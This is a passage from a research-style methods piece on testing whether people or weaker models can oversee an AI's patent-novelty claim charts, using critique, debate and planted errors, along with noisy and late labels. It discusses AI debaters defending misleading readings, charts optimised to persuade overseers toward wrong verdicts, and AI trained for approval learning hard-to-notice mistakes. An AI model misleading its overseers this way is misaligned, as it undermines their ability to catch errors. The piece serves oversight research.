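Knowing that a patent was litigated gives an overseer a clue about whether it is valid. GAO cites a study in which courts found about 40 per cent of litigated patents invalid, and cautions that these patents may not be typical. At the Board, 78 per cent of the claims that reached a final decision in fiscal year 2025 were found unpatentable.

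This knowledge can reverse a verdict. Suppose an overseer reads the cup's claim and reference R and judges the evidence to be twice as likely if the claim is novel as it would be if the claim were not. With no other information, the overseer should accept the claim. But if the overseer knows that the case comes from the Board's final decisions, the odds before reading anything are 78 to 22 against the claim. After reading, they are 78 to 44 against, a 64 per cent chance that the claim fails, so it would be sensible to reject the claim even though the overseer has read the documents correctly.

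Knowing the result is worse than knowing the odds, because someone who has heard that R defeated the claim will more easily see the red and green lamp as a display. Knowing the result could also influence how experimenters select passages, write instructions or discard "unclear" cases. They should fix the list of cases and the rules for excluding any of them before they know the answers.

Every case should reach the overseer in the same format, with no mention of a lawsuit, a challenger or the body that will decide. To check whether the remaining background hints at the result, the experimenter can show it to a few people without the claim or the reference and ask them to guess the result. If they do better than someone who always gives the more common answer, the experimenter has to cut the background further. Overseers should also report any patent they recognise.

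### A checklist and a design

| Check, in order | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on the claim text alone | It clearly beats guessing | Remove numerals; match claims by length, field and stage of examination |
| Run the AI without the reference | Its accuracy hardly falls | Change the cases or the prompt, and remove worked examples |
| Train a model on the passages alone, and swap the order of documents | It beats guessing, or verdicts change with the order | Supply the whole reference and shuffle the order |
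| Compare cases from before and after the AI's training ended | Accuracy drops, but an older model's does not | Use later or pending cases, without web access |
| Have professionals chart cases on which the AI and the examiner agree | They reject more of the recent ones | Replace the doubtful labels with the professionals' verdicts |
| Ask people to guess from the background alone | They beat the most common answer | Remove the history of the dispute |

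Matched claims and pending cases together avoid most of these faults, but they are awkward to combine. The usual match, between the original and amended versions of one claim, does not work for a pending case because the rejection of the original is already public. The experimenter can instead match amended claims from different applications:

1. Choose US applications in which the examiner rejected a claim as not novel over one reference and the applicant has replied with an amended claim. The examiner's next action must still be pending.
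2. Give the AI and the overseer the amended claim, the description as filed and the whole reference. Withhold the rejection and the applicant's reply.
3. Freeze the AI's analysis and the overseer's verdict.
4. When the next action appears, read whether the examiner maintained the novelty rejection over that reference or withdrew it because of the amendment. Leave out cases where the reason is unclear.
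5. Pair each maintained rejection with a withdrawn one in the same field, with a claim of similar length and a similar amount of added text. Do this before looking at the verdicts.

All the claims in this design are amended, so signs of amendment no longer distinguish the novel claims from the others. An examiner thought each reference was close enough to defeat the original claim, and the label applies to the exact text the overseer read. The experimenter should still train a claim-only baseline on the finished pairs, because some kinds of amendment may succeed more often than others. Overseers also have to be ready when the applicant replies, since the examiner may act soon afterwards.

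The design does not protect against an examiner who used AI to compare the amended claim with the reference. The experimenter still needs professionals to chart a sample of the cases, and they should do so before the examiner's next action appears, so that they don't have hindsight either.

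## Running an oversight experiment on prior-art mapping

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people or weaker models oversee an AI's judgment of patent novelty. Among the nearest studies, Ikoma and Mitamura's had one human reader, who worked without an AI. A registered trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, gives an AI tool to a random group of patent lawyers, but they use it to draft patents. In *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026) had language models argue over contract questions. Adding a model as judge raised accuracy in all three set-ups, but the study had no human judge, and contract questions don't involve comparison with an earlier document. An experimenter therefore has to adapt methods tested on other subjects.

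### Overseers, charts and time

Overseers could be lay readers, engineers from another field, or weaker AI models. Lay readers are the easiest to recruit, but they know neither the technology nor the law. Engineers can follow a technical description, so comparing them with lay readers would show how much of the difficulty is legal. Both groups need the same short tutorial on the novelty rule and how to read a claim. Otherwise, the experiment will partly measure who already knew the rule.

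Weaker models can judge thousands of cases cheaply, but they are unreliable substitutes for people. In Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models that imitated particular kinds of people judged 78.5 per cent of debates correctly, compared with 70.1 per cent for real people. In a newer study, described below, debate helped people but not most models. Models are best used to find faults in the procedure before people take part.

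The AI delivers a claim chart with one row per feature. Each row contains a quotation from the reference, its paragraph number, a short explanation and a yes or no. A program works out the verdict from the rows and should also check that every quotation appears word for word in the reference, so that overseers can spend their time judging whether the passage discloses the feature.

At 240 words a minute, an 11,700-word reference takes about 49 minutes to read. An overseer with 20 minutes per case could read about two fifths of it and would have to rely on the AI to find the important passages. The time limit should be the same for every method and include the time spent reading the AI's arguments. Otherwise, a method could appear better just because it gave overseers longer to think.

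Each overseer should give a verdict and a probability before seeing any AI material, and again afterwards. Every case should go through every method, but with different overseers, because someone who has already judged the cup in a debate can't judge it afresh.

| Arm | What the overseer gets, besides the claim, the description and the reference | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided review | Nothing | Guessing, and the AI's own accuracy |
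| AI assistance | The chart, and a chance to question the AI | Accepting every chart |
| AI critique | The chart and one critique by a second AI | AI assistance |
| Debate | Arguments from two AIs for opposite verdicts | AI critique |
| Feature-by-feature checking | One row at a time, with a program combining the answers | Judging the whole chart |

### Unaided review and AI assistance

In the unaided arm, the overseer fills in the chart alone. For the cup, a lay reader would probably find the double wall and the heat sensor. They would then take "display" in its everyday sense, decide that a lamp is not one, and call the claim novel. If the applicant's description defines a display as a screen, that answer is right, but the reader may have reached it without reading the description. Asking overseers to cite the passage that settles each row reveals such lucky answers.

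With AI assistance, the overseer gets the finished chart and can question the AI about it. Bowman and colleagues' 2022 trial made this look promising, because people who questioned a chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and unaided people. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the factual exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. The researchers suggest that people simply answered the questions they knew and trusted the chatbot on the rest. That strategy stops working once the AI knows everything the overseer knows.

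They then ran two experiments on questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, using AI answers that were right 75 per cent of the time. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, taking about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55 per cent alone to 71 per cent after they talked to the AI, below the 75 per cent they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Reading the arguments made no clear difference overall, but those participants did better on the questions the AI had got wrong.

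In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of points to check, written by the same AI. Those with the list scored 73 per cent, and those without it scored 74 per cent. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. The basic pay was $17.50 a question, or about $89,000 for all the participants.

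A patent experiment should therefore compare assisted overseers with a rule of accepting every chart, and report separately how often the overseers accept good charts and how often they reject bad ones. The AI should also keep to its original chart during the conversation, because an overseer hasn't caught a mistake if the AI abandons its reading of "display" as soon as someone asks about it. In the first experiment, participants overcame a wrong AI answer in 72 conversations, but in 20 of these the AI had switched to the right answer.

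### AI critique

In the critique arm, a second AI reads the chart and writes one response, which may agree or disagree with it. For the cup, it might give the overseer one specific point to check by writing that row (c) depends on treating a lamp as a display, and quoting the sentence in the applicant's description that defines a display as a screen.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critique on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges rejected more wrong answers. They rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made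 no difference.

The researchers say that for a pairing to succeed, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the answers much less often once it could read the critic's opinion. Because they tested only five pairings, the researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis. Letting the two sides reply to each other produced no measurable improvement, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less work.

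An experimenter can test both conditions in a pilot. The critic and the unaided overseers judge the same charts, and if the critic does no better than the overseers, the critic arm is unlikely to help. The software can also record whether overseers open the paragraph the critic cites.

### Debate between two AIs

In the debate arm, each AI must defend one verdict. Both have the claim, the description and the reference. They submit short arguments at the same time in each round, for a fixed number of rounds. The overseer decides after the last round.

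Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates about stories that the judge could not read. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, but the advantage shrank when judges could read the story too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) used models as judges and added mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen side. According to Recchia and colleagues, when the AI could choose its side, debate had no consistent advantage overall but helped when the AI was wrong.

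Patent references fall between these two situations because the overseer has the whole document but no time to read it all. With a 20-minute limit, debate may mainly help overseers find the right passage, as it did with the hidden stories. Giving some overseers two hours for the same cases would show whether debate also helps them judge what the passage means.

Consultancy can also be a misleading baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, explain the problem with a judge who believes everything the AI says. When one model could choose which side to argue, it chose the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so this judge would score over 90 per cent without overseeing anything. Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures whether honesty pays:

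ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. Suppose the cup is novel. If overseers give "novel" a probability of 0.8 when the AI argues for it, and "not novel" a probability of 0.6 when the AI argues for that, the score is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. A positive score means the AI does better by telling the truth. In a small test on 100 school mathematics questions with a model as judge, debate scored highest, and consultancy scored lower than a judge working alone.

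*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human judges. Its experiments had 507 participants and covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Each AI debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it at about 50 per cent. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but after a debate, judges were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time.

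Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one. A patent experiment that uses several overseers per case should therefore collect their votes before they talk to each other.

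### The cup in a debate

Suppose the applicant's description contains the sentence "a display is a screen that shows a value". Reference R shows only a lamp, so the claim is novel. One AI has to argue that the claim is not novel.

That AI accurately quotes paragraph 21 of R, which describes an indicator on the removable top wall, and says that the top wall is the lid and that the lamp displays the state of the drink. The opposing AI quotes the applicant's definition. The overseer finds that sentence in the description and sees that a lamp shows no value. The debate catches the misleading reading because the missing evidence was a single sentence that the opponent had a reason to look for.

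The overseer can also accept the same reading if the opponent disputes the wrong point. Suppose the opponent argues that R puts the lamp on a wall, whereas the claim requires a lid. The first AI easily shows that the removable top wall is the lid. The overseer sees the first AI win the only exchange and accepts the whole chart, although nobody has discussed the meaning of "display".

The case is harder if the description contains no definition but always shows a screen. The first AI can then reply that examiners give words their broadest reasonable meaning and that an example in a description does not normally limit a claim. The opponent can reply that the meaning must still be reasonable to people who make such cups. Both sides have quoted accurately and cited real legal rules, so a lay overseer has little basis for choosing between them except which argument sounds better.

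Debate can also fail when the claim is not novel. If the description defines a display as "any element that makes the state of the drink visible", R's lamp counts as one. But most overseers will initially assume that a display is a screen, and the AI arguing for novelty only has to confirm that belief. The test should contain equal numbers of cases where the everyday meaning is right and where it is wrong.

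### Feature-by-feature checking

Here, overseers judge one row of the chart at a time, and a program applies the novelty rule to their answers. This makes each question smaller and lets several people share a chart. *ToC* (2025) describes a similar division of work between AI agents, in which one checks each element of a claim against the prior art and another rewrites the claim. But easier questions do not guarantee a better verdict. When Knappich and colleagues' largest model checked features separately, it was better at identifying the new ones but worse at judging whole claims.

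For the cup, the order of the steps matters. If the overseer sees "a display on the lid" beside paragraph 21, the lamp looks like a reasonable match and they accept the misleading reading. If they must first look up "display" in the applicant's description and write down what it means, they compare the lamp with "a screen that shows a value" and reject the misleading reading without needing a second AI.

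Checkers can also miss an error when they check the rows separately. Suppose R describes two cups, one with the sensor and the other with the lamp. Each row has a genuine passage, so every checker answers yes, but neither cup has all the features and the claim is novel. The chart therefore needs an extra row for whether one embodiment in R contains all the features, connected as the claim requires, and someone who has seen the whole chart must judge that row.

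The rows can go to different specialists. An electronics engineer might judge the sensor, while a patent attorney decides what "display" means. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, work out how to measure an AI's accuracy when each specialist can only rule one option out. Suppose a claim has *K* features, exactly one of which is new, and the AI says which. The experimenter picks a feature at random and asks a specialist in that area whether it is the new one. The answer is usually no. If *q* is the share of these "no" answers in which the specialist ruled out a feature other than the AI's choice, the AI's accuracy is about

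(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With six features and *q* at 94 per cent, the AI's accuracy is 5 × 0.94 − 4, or 70 per cent. Matching the precision of full answers here would take nearly seven times as many of these partial answers. The formula assumes that specialists make no mistakes and that only one feature is new, so the experimenter would have to choose claims with a single added feature.

A single missing feature settles whether a claim is novel, so one specialist's answer can be enough to decide the question. So an experimenter with a limited budget should have a second specialist check any "missing" answer that decides the verdict.

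### Planting mapping errors

Late labels may take months to arrive, and some will be wrong. An experimenter who puts deliberate errors in some charts knows the right answers straight away. Every arm should include some of these charts, mixed with correct ones.

| Planted error | Example in the cup's chart |
|---|---|
| Missing definition | Row (c) matches the lamp with "display" and leaves out the applicant's definition |
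| Shortened quotation | R says "unlike cups with a screen on the lid, this cup has a lamp", and the chart quotes only "a screen on the lid" |
| Merged embodiments | The sensor comes from one of R's cups and the lamp from another |
| False absence | Row (b) says "no" because R never uses the words "temperature sensor", although paragraph 15 describes a heat sensor |

*FindTheFlaws*, a group of datasets by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), shows how much work it takes to write convincing errors. A language model drafted 198 false solutions to difficult science questions, and experts revised 165 of them so that a non-expert would probably miss the mistake even with time to search the internet. For another dataset, the researchers had a model insert errors into 187 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and science, and kept only 95 after review. Four of those still reached the right answer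 by coincidence.

For patents, a professional should first confirm that the original chart is correct, then edit the error that the model plants in it. A second professional, who doesn't know which row has changed, should try to find the error. The model should also reword the correct charts, so that overseers can't recognise the altered ones by their style.

Overseers should say which row is wrong and why, because people often reject a bad argument without finding its flaw. In *FindTheFlaws*, programmers who read arguments about computer code correctly judged whether the conclusion was right 92 per cent of the time. But when the conclusion was wrong, their explanation of the mistake matched the reference explanation only 60 per cent of the time. When the conclusion was right but the reasoning was flawed, their explanation matched only 26 per cent of the time. Some mismatches may reflect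 real disagreement about what counted as the error. Explanations are easier to score with a chart, because the experimenter knows which row was changed. Some charts should have a planted error that leaves the verdict unchanged, such as a false "no" in row (b) when the feature in row (c) is missing from R.

What overseers are told about the AI's error rate can also affect their judgments. Partway through the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, the researchers told the doctors that the AI was right on only 20 per cent of the questions. One doctor's agreement with the AI fell from 69 to 58 per cent, while the others' combined agreement rate did not change. Every arm should therefore get the same statement about the AI's reliability. Overseers can be told that half of the charts contain an error if that is true, but their results won't show how alert they would be to errors from an AI that is nearly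 always right.

Planted errors may also differ from an AI's own mistakes, so the experimenter should report the two separately. If a method catches planted errors but does no better than the other methods on the late labels, overseers may have learned to recognize signs that an error was planted.

### How well the methods suit claim charts

The main advantage of patents is that much of the evidence can be quoted, and an overseer can check a quoted paragraph in a minute. This matters because Elasky and colleagues' judges benefited from a critic when they checked what it said. Patent procedure is also adversarial, so debaters have real arguments to copy. A claim is already a list of features, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent a way to divide it up.

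However, the features aren't fully separate. R uses "wall" for every outer surface, so an overseer who misunderstands that word may get both row (a) and row (c) wrong. Rows also mix legal and technical questions, so an engineer may know exactly what the lamp does but not whether the applicant's description limits the word "display".

Showing that something is absent is harder still, because no quotation can prove it. Debate partly solves this, because the opponent can refute "R shows no screen" with one passage, and failure to find one is some evidence that none exists. As with an empty search, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the AI finds such passages when they exist. The experimenter can measure this rate with the false-absence charts and tell overseers the result.

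### From patent claims to research tasks

AI safety researchers are interested in such experiments partly because they hope to use AI to do safety research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody has shown how to oversee that research reliably. Much of it consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people tend to misjudge in consistent ways. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about the honesty of a larger one. The paper argues that training an AI to win human approval on such tasks leaves it with the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

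Methods such as debate try to break a hard question into easier ones, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgments, and that someone has to combine answers whose errors are related. For example, ten studies suggesting that a system is safe are weak evidence if they share a false assumption.

They propose testing oversight methods on tasks that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for others, and on finished research problems whose results came out after the AI's training ended. Prior-art mapping fits the first kind well. Pending cases share the main advantage of the second, which is that the AI can't have seen the outcome in training. The dispute over "display" is a fair example of a small question that still needs judgment.

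Patents are much weaker as a test of combining evidence, because the novelty rule largely determines how to combine the judgments on each row. It would help to ask overseers for a probability for each row and for the whole claim, to see whether they notice links between rows. Suppose an overseer gives an 80 per cent chance that R discloses row (a) and the same for row (c). The chance that R discloses both is 64 per cent if the rows are independent, but 80 per cent if both depend entirely on the meaning of "wall". A safety assessment, however, may involve hundreds of links that nobody has identified.

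The experiment also needs to include pressure to persuade. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* raises the concern that, on questions that are hard to verify, AI systems' persuasiveness will grow faster than their accuracy. An experimenter can imitate this by having the AI write twenty charts for the wrong verdict and using the one a separate model finds most convincing. An earlier result suggests that debate may work better than consultancy under such pressure. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate, while training a lone consultant to persuade them did not.

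Transfer is most plausible for research tasks that resemble a patent search. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) surveys AI systems that generate research ideas and describes their novelty checks. One standalone method, NovaScore, splits a document into units of content and compares each with a bank of earlier ones, much as a patent examiner compares features. But a research idea has no claim that defines what must be new, and no patent office will later rule on its novelty. An experimenter could test transfer by giving the same overseers both patent cases and finished research problems, with the same methods and time limits. If critique beats debate on patents but loses to it on research problems, patent results are a poor guide to which method to use for research.

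## Scoring results when the answers are noisy and arrive late

An oversight experiment produces an overseer's verdict and probability for every claim under every method. To rank the methods, the experimenter must score these against labels, some of which are wrong and some of which do not exist yet. Researchers who evaluate medical tests also have to compare them with biopsies or diagnoses that can be wrong, and many of their solutions work for patents.

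### Random errors in the labels

Suppose an overseer's verdict is right with probability *A* and the label is wrong with probability *e*, and neither error makes the other more likely. On a yes-or-no question, the verdict matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

observed accuracy = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e* = *e* + *A*(1 − 2*e*).

If 15 per cent of the labels are wrong, overseers who are actually right 80 per cent of the time with an AI critique and 70 per cent of the time with AI assistance alone will score 71 and 64 per cent. This shrinks the measured difference from ten points to seven.

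For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each arm needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

claims, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the observed accuracies. With perfect labels this comes to about 290, and with 15 per cent noise to about 700.

That calculation assumes that each arm judges a separate sample of claims. If both arms judge every claim, fewer claims are needed, because a wrong label is wrong for both. When the two overseers give the same verdict, they both gain the point or both lose it, so the label cannot change the gap between their scores. In *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of how well language models judge the running time and memory use of programs, all the models are likewise scored against the same labels. Treating the label errors as separate for each model overstated the uncertainty in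 the gap between two models by a factor of 1.8 to 3.

For paired arms, the number of claims needed is about 7.85(*D* − *g*²)/*g*², where *g* is the observed gap and *D* is the share of claims on which the two methods give different verdicts. If the overseers' mistakes are unrelated, *D* is 38 per cent in this example and the experimenter needs about 600 claims. But overseers probably fail on many of the same hard claims. If that lowers *D* to 25 per cent, about 390 are enough.

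### Errors that the AI and the label share

The AI and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If *b* is the share of all claims on which both are wrong, then

agreement = *A* − *e* + 2*b*.

Suppose an AI is right about 80 per cent of claims, and 15 per cent of the labels are again wrong. If the errors are independent, *b* is 3 per cent and the AI agrees with the label on 71 per cent of claims. If the AI repeats every label error, *b* is 15 per cent and agreement rises to 95 per cent, even though the AI is still wrong about 20 per cent of claims.

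The formula also applies to overseers, so the observed gap between two methods is the true gap plus twice the difference in *b*. Critique, with its true lead of ten points, will rank below assistance if the assisted overseers share the label's error on more than an extra 5 per cent of all claims, which is a third of the mislabelled ones. Adding claims makes the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, found the same pattern in simulated comparisons of two medical tests, which were badly biased only when one test shared the errors of the reference diagnosis and the other did not.

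Examiners and overseers will probably share some mistakes even if nobody copies anybody, because a claim that confuses an examiner will often confuse an overseer too. Examiners' use of AI can add to these shared mistakes. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), language models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and models acting as judges favour other models that make similar mistakes.

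Experimenters can also make the label noise worse by choosing "hard" cases, those that an AI gets wrong according to the label. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition that people have relabelled twice. About 11 per cent of the original labels were wrong, but among the photographs that all 66 main classifiers got "wrong", the figure was 61 per cent. Patents would show a similar effect. If 15 per cent of the labels are wrong and the AI's errors are independent of the label errors, bad labels would account for 41 per cent of the apparent mistakes of an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent for an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time.

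Having experts recheck only the claims on which the overseer and the label disagree is just as risky. Correcting a label in this group can only raise the overseer's score, while claims on which both are wrong still count as correct. Medical researchers call this method discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for imperfect reference tests, notes that it is generally not recommended because its estimates are biased.

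### When one kind of label error is more common

So far *e* has been the same for novel and non-novel claims. In practice examiners probably call a non-novel claim novel more often than the reverse, as the earlier example of a six-feature claim suggested. Suppose they label 5 per cent of truly novel claims "not novel" (*e*₁) and 20 per cent of truly non-novel claims "novel" (*e*₀).

Unequal error rates in the labels can make equally good methods score differently. Suppose half of the claims in a test are truly novel. Overseers using one method are right on 90 per cent of the novel claims and 60 per cent of the others, and with a second method the two figures are reversed. Both methods have a true accuracy of 75 per cent, but against these labels the first scores 71 per cent and the second 66.5 per cent, because the first leans towards "novel".

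Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction for this. They take it from a 1978 paper on disease screening and use it where an unreliable AI judge marks the answers of other models. For patents, the experimenter applies it separately to the claims that overseers accepted as novel and to those they rejected. If a group has *N* claims and *L* of them carry the label "novel", the estimated number of truly novel claims is

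(*L* − *e*₀*N*) / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁).

Here is the first method on 400 claims:

| Overseer's verdict | Label "novel" | Label "not novel" | Truly novel (estimate) | Truly not novel (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 187 | 73 | (187 − 52) / 0.75 = 180 | 80 |
| Not novel | 43 | 97 | (43 − 28) / 0.75 = 20 | 120 |

By the raw counts, overseers appear to recognise 81 per cent of novel claims (187 of 230), but the corrected figure is 90 per cent (180 of 200). In medicine the adjustment can be larger. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed an earlier study that had compared a test for precancerous cells with an imperfect biopsy. Correction raised the estimated share of real cases that the test caught from 65 to 89 per cent.

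Lee and colleagues' estimate stays valid if the mix of novel and non-novel claims changes, provided the two error rates do not. An experimenter could therefore measure the rates on Board decisions, where most claims fail, and apply them to a balanced test, as long as the same kind of decision-maker labeled both sets.

The correction makes the result less certain, because dividing by 0.75 magnifies the random variation and the error rates are themselves estimates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with error rates of 30 and 10 per cent, it took about 200 expert-checked cases to get a confidence interval narrower than ten points. The correction can also produce impossible results. If only 25 of the rejected claims had been labelled "novel", the formula would have put the number of truly novel claims at minus four. In Umemneku Chikere and colleagues' simulations, such results appeared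 when one class made up less than a tenth of the cases. The simulations also showed that the correction fails when the test and the reference make the same mistakes.

### Cases that never get a decision

Some labels never arrive, because parties settle or the office declines to open a trial. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give the example of a lender that only learns whether people repay if it lends to them.

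Suppose the experimenter freezes the overseers' verdicts on 300 disputed claims, 200 of them mechanical and 100 about software. Two years later, 150 of the mechanical claims have a decision, and the overseers were right on 120. Only 25 of the software claims have a decision, and the overseers were right on 15. Their raw score is 135 out of 175, or 77 per cent, but 150 of those 175 claims are mechanical.

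Weighting each decided claim by the inverse of its chance of being decided restores the balance between mechanical and software claims. A mechanical claim had a 75 per cent chance of being decided, so each decided one counts as 1/0.75, or 1.33 claims. A software claim had a 25 per cent chance, so each decided one counts as four. The weighted accuracy is (120 × 1.33 + 15 × 4)/300, or about 73 per cent.

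This method assumes that, within each field, overseers are as accurate on undecided claims as on decided ones, and that every kind of claim has a real chance of being decided. The first assumption is doubtful because parties tend to settle one-sided disputes. The data cannot refute it, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) points out, because checking it would require the missing answers. The experimenter can make it more plausible by including in the weights a measure of how close each case is, such as how much the overseers' first probabilities differed.

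When the second assumption nearly fails, a few cases get very large weights. In *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, a 2026 study of hospital blood tests, 626 patient episodes had less than a 1 per cent estimated chance of getting a particular heart test, and only three of them got it. Capping the extreme weights lowered the estimated share of positive results from 10.9 to 8.5 per cent. The experimenter should therefore use a few hundred Board decisions to represent the disputes that were pending when the study began, which is more realistic than weighting them to represent all patents.

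If the assumptions are too doubtful, the experimenter can report bounds. The overseers' accuracy is 45 per cent if they were wrong on all 125 undecided claims and 87 per cent if they were right on all of them. This range is too wide to be very informative, but a modest assumption narrows it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends limiting how far the undecided cases may differ from the decided ones. If accuracy on the two groups may differ by up to ten points in each field, the range is 69 to 78 per cent.

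Bounds on the gap between two methods can be much tighter than bounds on each method's score, because an undecided claim affects the gap only if the methods gave different verdicts on it. Suppose critique leads assistance by 15 correct verdicts on the decided claims. If the two differ on only ten undecided claims, critique stays ahead whatever the missing answers are. If they differ on thirty, either method could be ahead, and the experimenter can ask experts to settle those thirty.

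### Rescoring as rulings arrive

The experimenter can first score overseers' verdicts against examiners' labels and publish a ranking of methods within months. Over the following years, appeal and Board decisions replace some of those labels where they concern the same claim text and the same reference, while the overseers' verdicts stay unchanged. The experimenter should fix the rescoring dates at the start, perhaps at 12 and 24 months, so that nobody can stop when a favoured method is ahead.

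Each version of the labels needs to stay available. The closest precedent is *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected edition of a test about long documents. Its release includes the original file, the corrected file and a record of every change. Thirteen entries in that record lack a reason because the first reviewers did not write one down and later reviewers chose not to invent one. For a patent claim, a similar record would give the old and new labels, the body that decided, the date and the reason for the change.

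Its corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently but that were marked wrong, so the error rate of the whole test is still unknown. Patent rulings are also a selected sample, because they come from claims that somebody thought worth contesting. If the Board overturns a fifth of the examiner labels it reviews, the error rate among the other labels may be different.

To show whether changes in the labels affect the ranking of methods, the experimenter should report how often two methods change places. Five methods make ten pairs, so if two pairs reverse between the first and second versions of the labels, the reversal rate is 20 per cent. Both versions must be scored on the same claims, or the effect of new cases will look like the effect of changed labels. Some reversals will be between methods that were practically tied. The experimenter can identify these by drawing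 many random samples from the claims, with replacement, and counting how often each method in a pair wins under each version.

Results from other fields suggest that whether correcting the labels reverses a ranking depends on how close the competitors are and how bad the labels were. In Guo's test, scoring against corrected labels moved none of the ten best models by more than two places. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (January 2026), a study of systems that turn questions into database queries, found only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether systems can tell which meaning of a word a writer intended, reports that label noise determines the ranking once systems pass 90 per cent accuracy.

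### Settling a sample now with experts

The experimenter can pay patent professionals to decide some of the claims instead of waiting. The professionals can answer exactly the question the overseer gets, from the same claim, description and reference, and no claim drops out because of a settlement.

Three experts who vote separately are probably enough. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* reports that all the doctors on a diagnostic panel thought three members were enough, and cites evidence that a majority vote is about as accurate as a forced consensus. If each expert is wrong 15 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only 6 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but still 15 per cent when they all make the same mistakes.

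The experts must not see the AI's chart. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, a 2026 study of AI that reads heart traces, is a good model. Five specialists read each trace without the AI's output, and the majority set the answer. A cardiologist decided the cases with no majority and checked a random sample of the cases the panel had called negative. Patent experts should also give a probability for each claim. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, used simulations to examine how forcing a panel to answer yes or no can bias the measured accuracy of a test.

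Experts could either decide the test claims themselves or measure the error rates of the official labels so that the experimenter can correct for them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives when the second use is more efficient. By its formula, correction is more efficient for overseers who are right 80 per cent of the time only if fewer than about 11 per cent of the labels are wrong. If 15 per cent are wrong, it is more efficient for experts to decide the claims themselves, however accurate the overseers are. In the paper's own tests, which used AI judges in place of official labels, correction reduced the number of expert labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of models on one set of questions and in none on another.

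That result concerns the accuracy of a single method. The experimenter can rank two methods without knowing *e* as long as the errors are independent, but needs experts to check whether they are.

### Scoring stated probabilities

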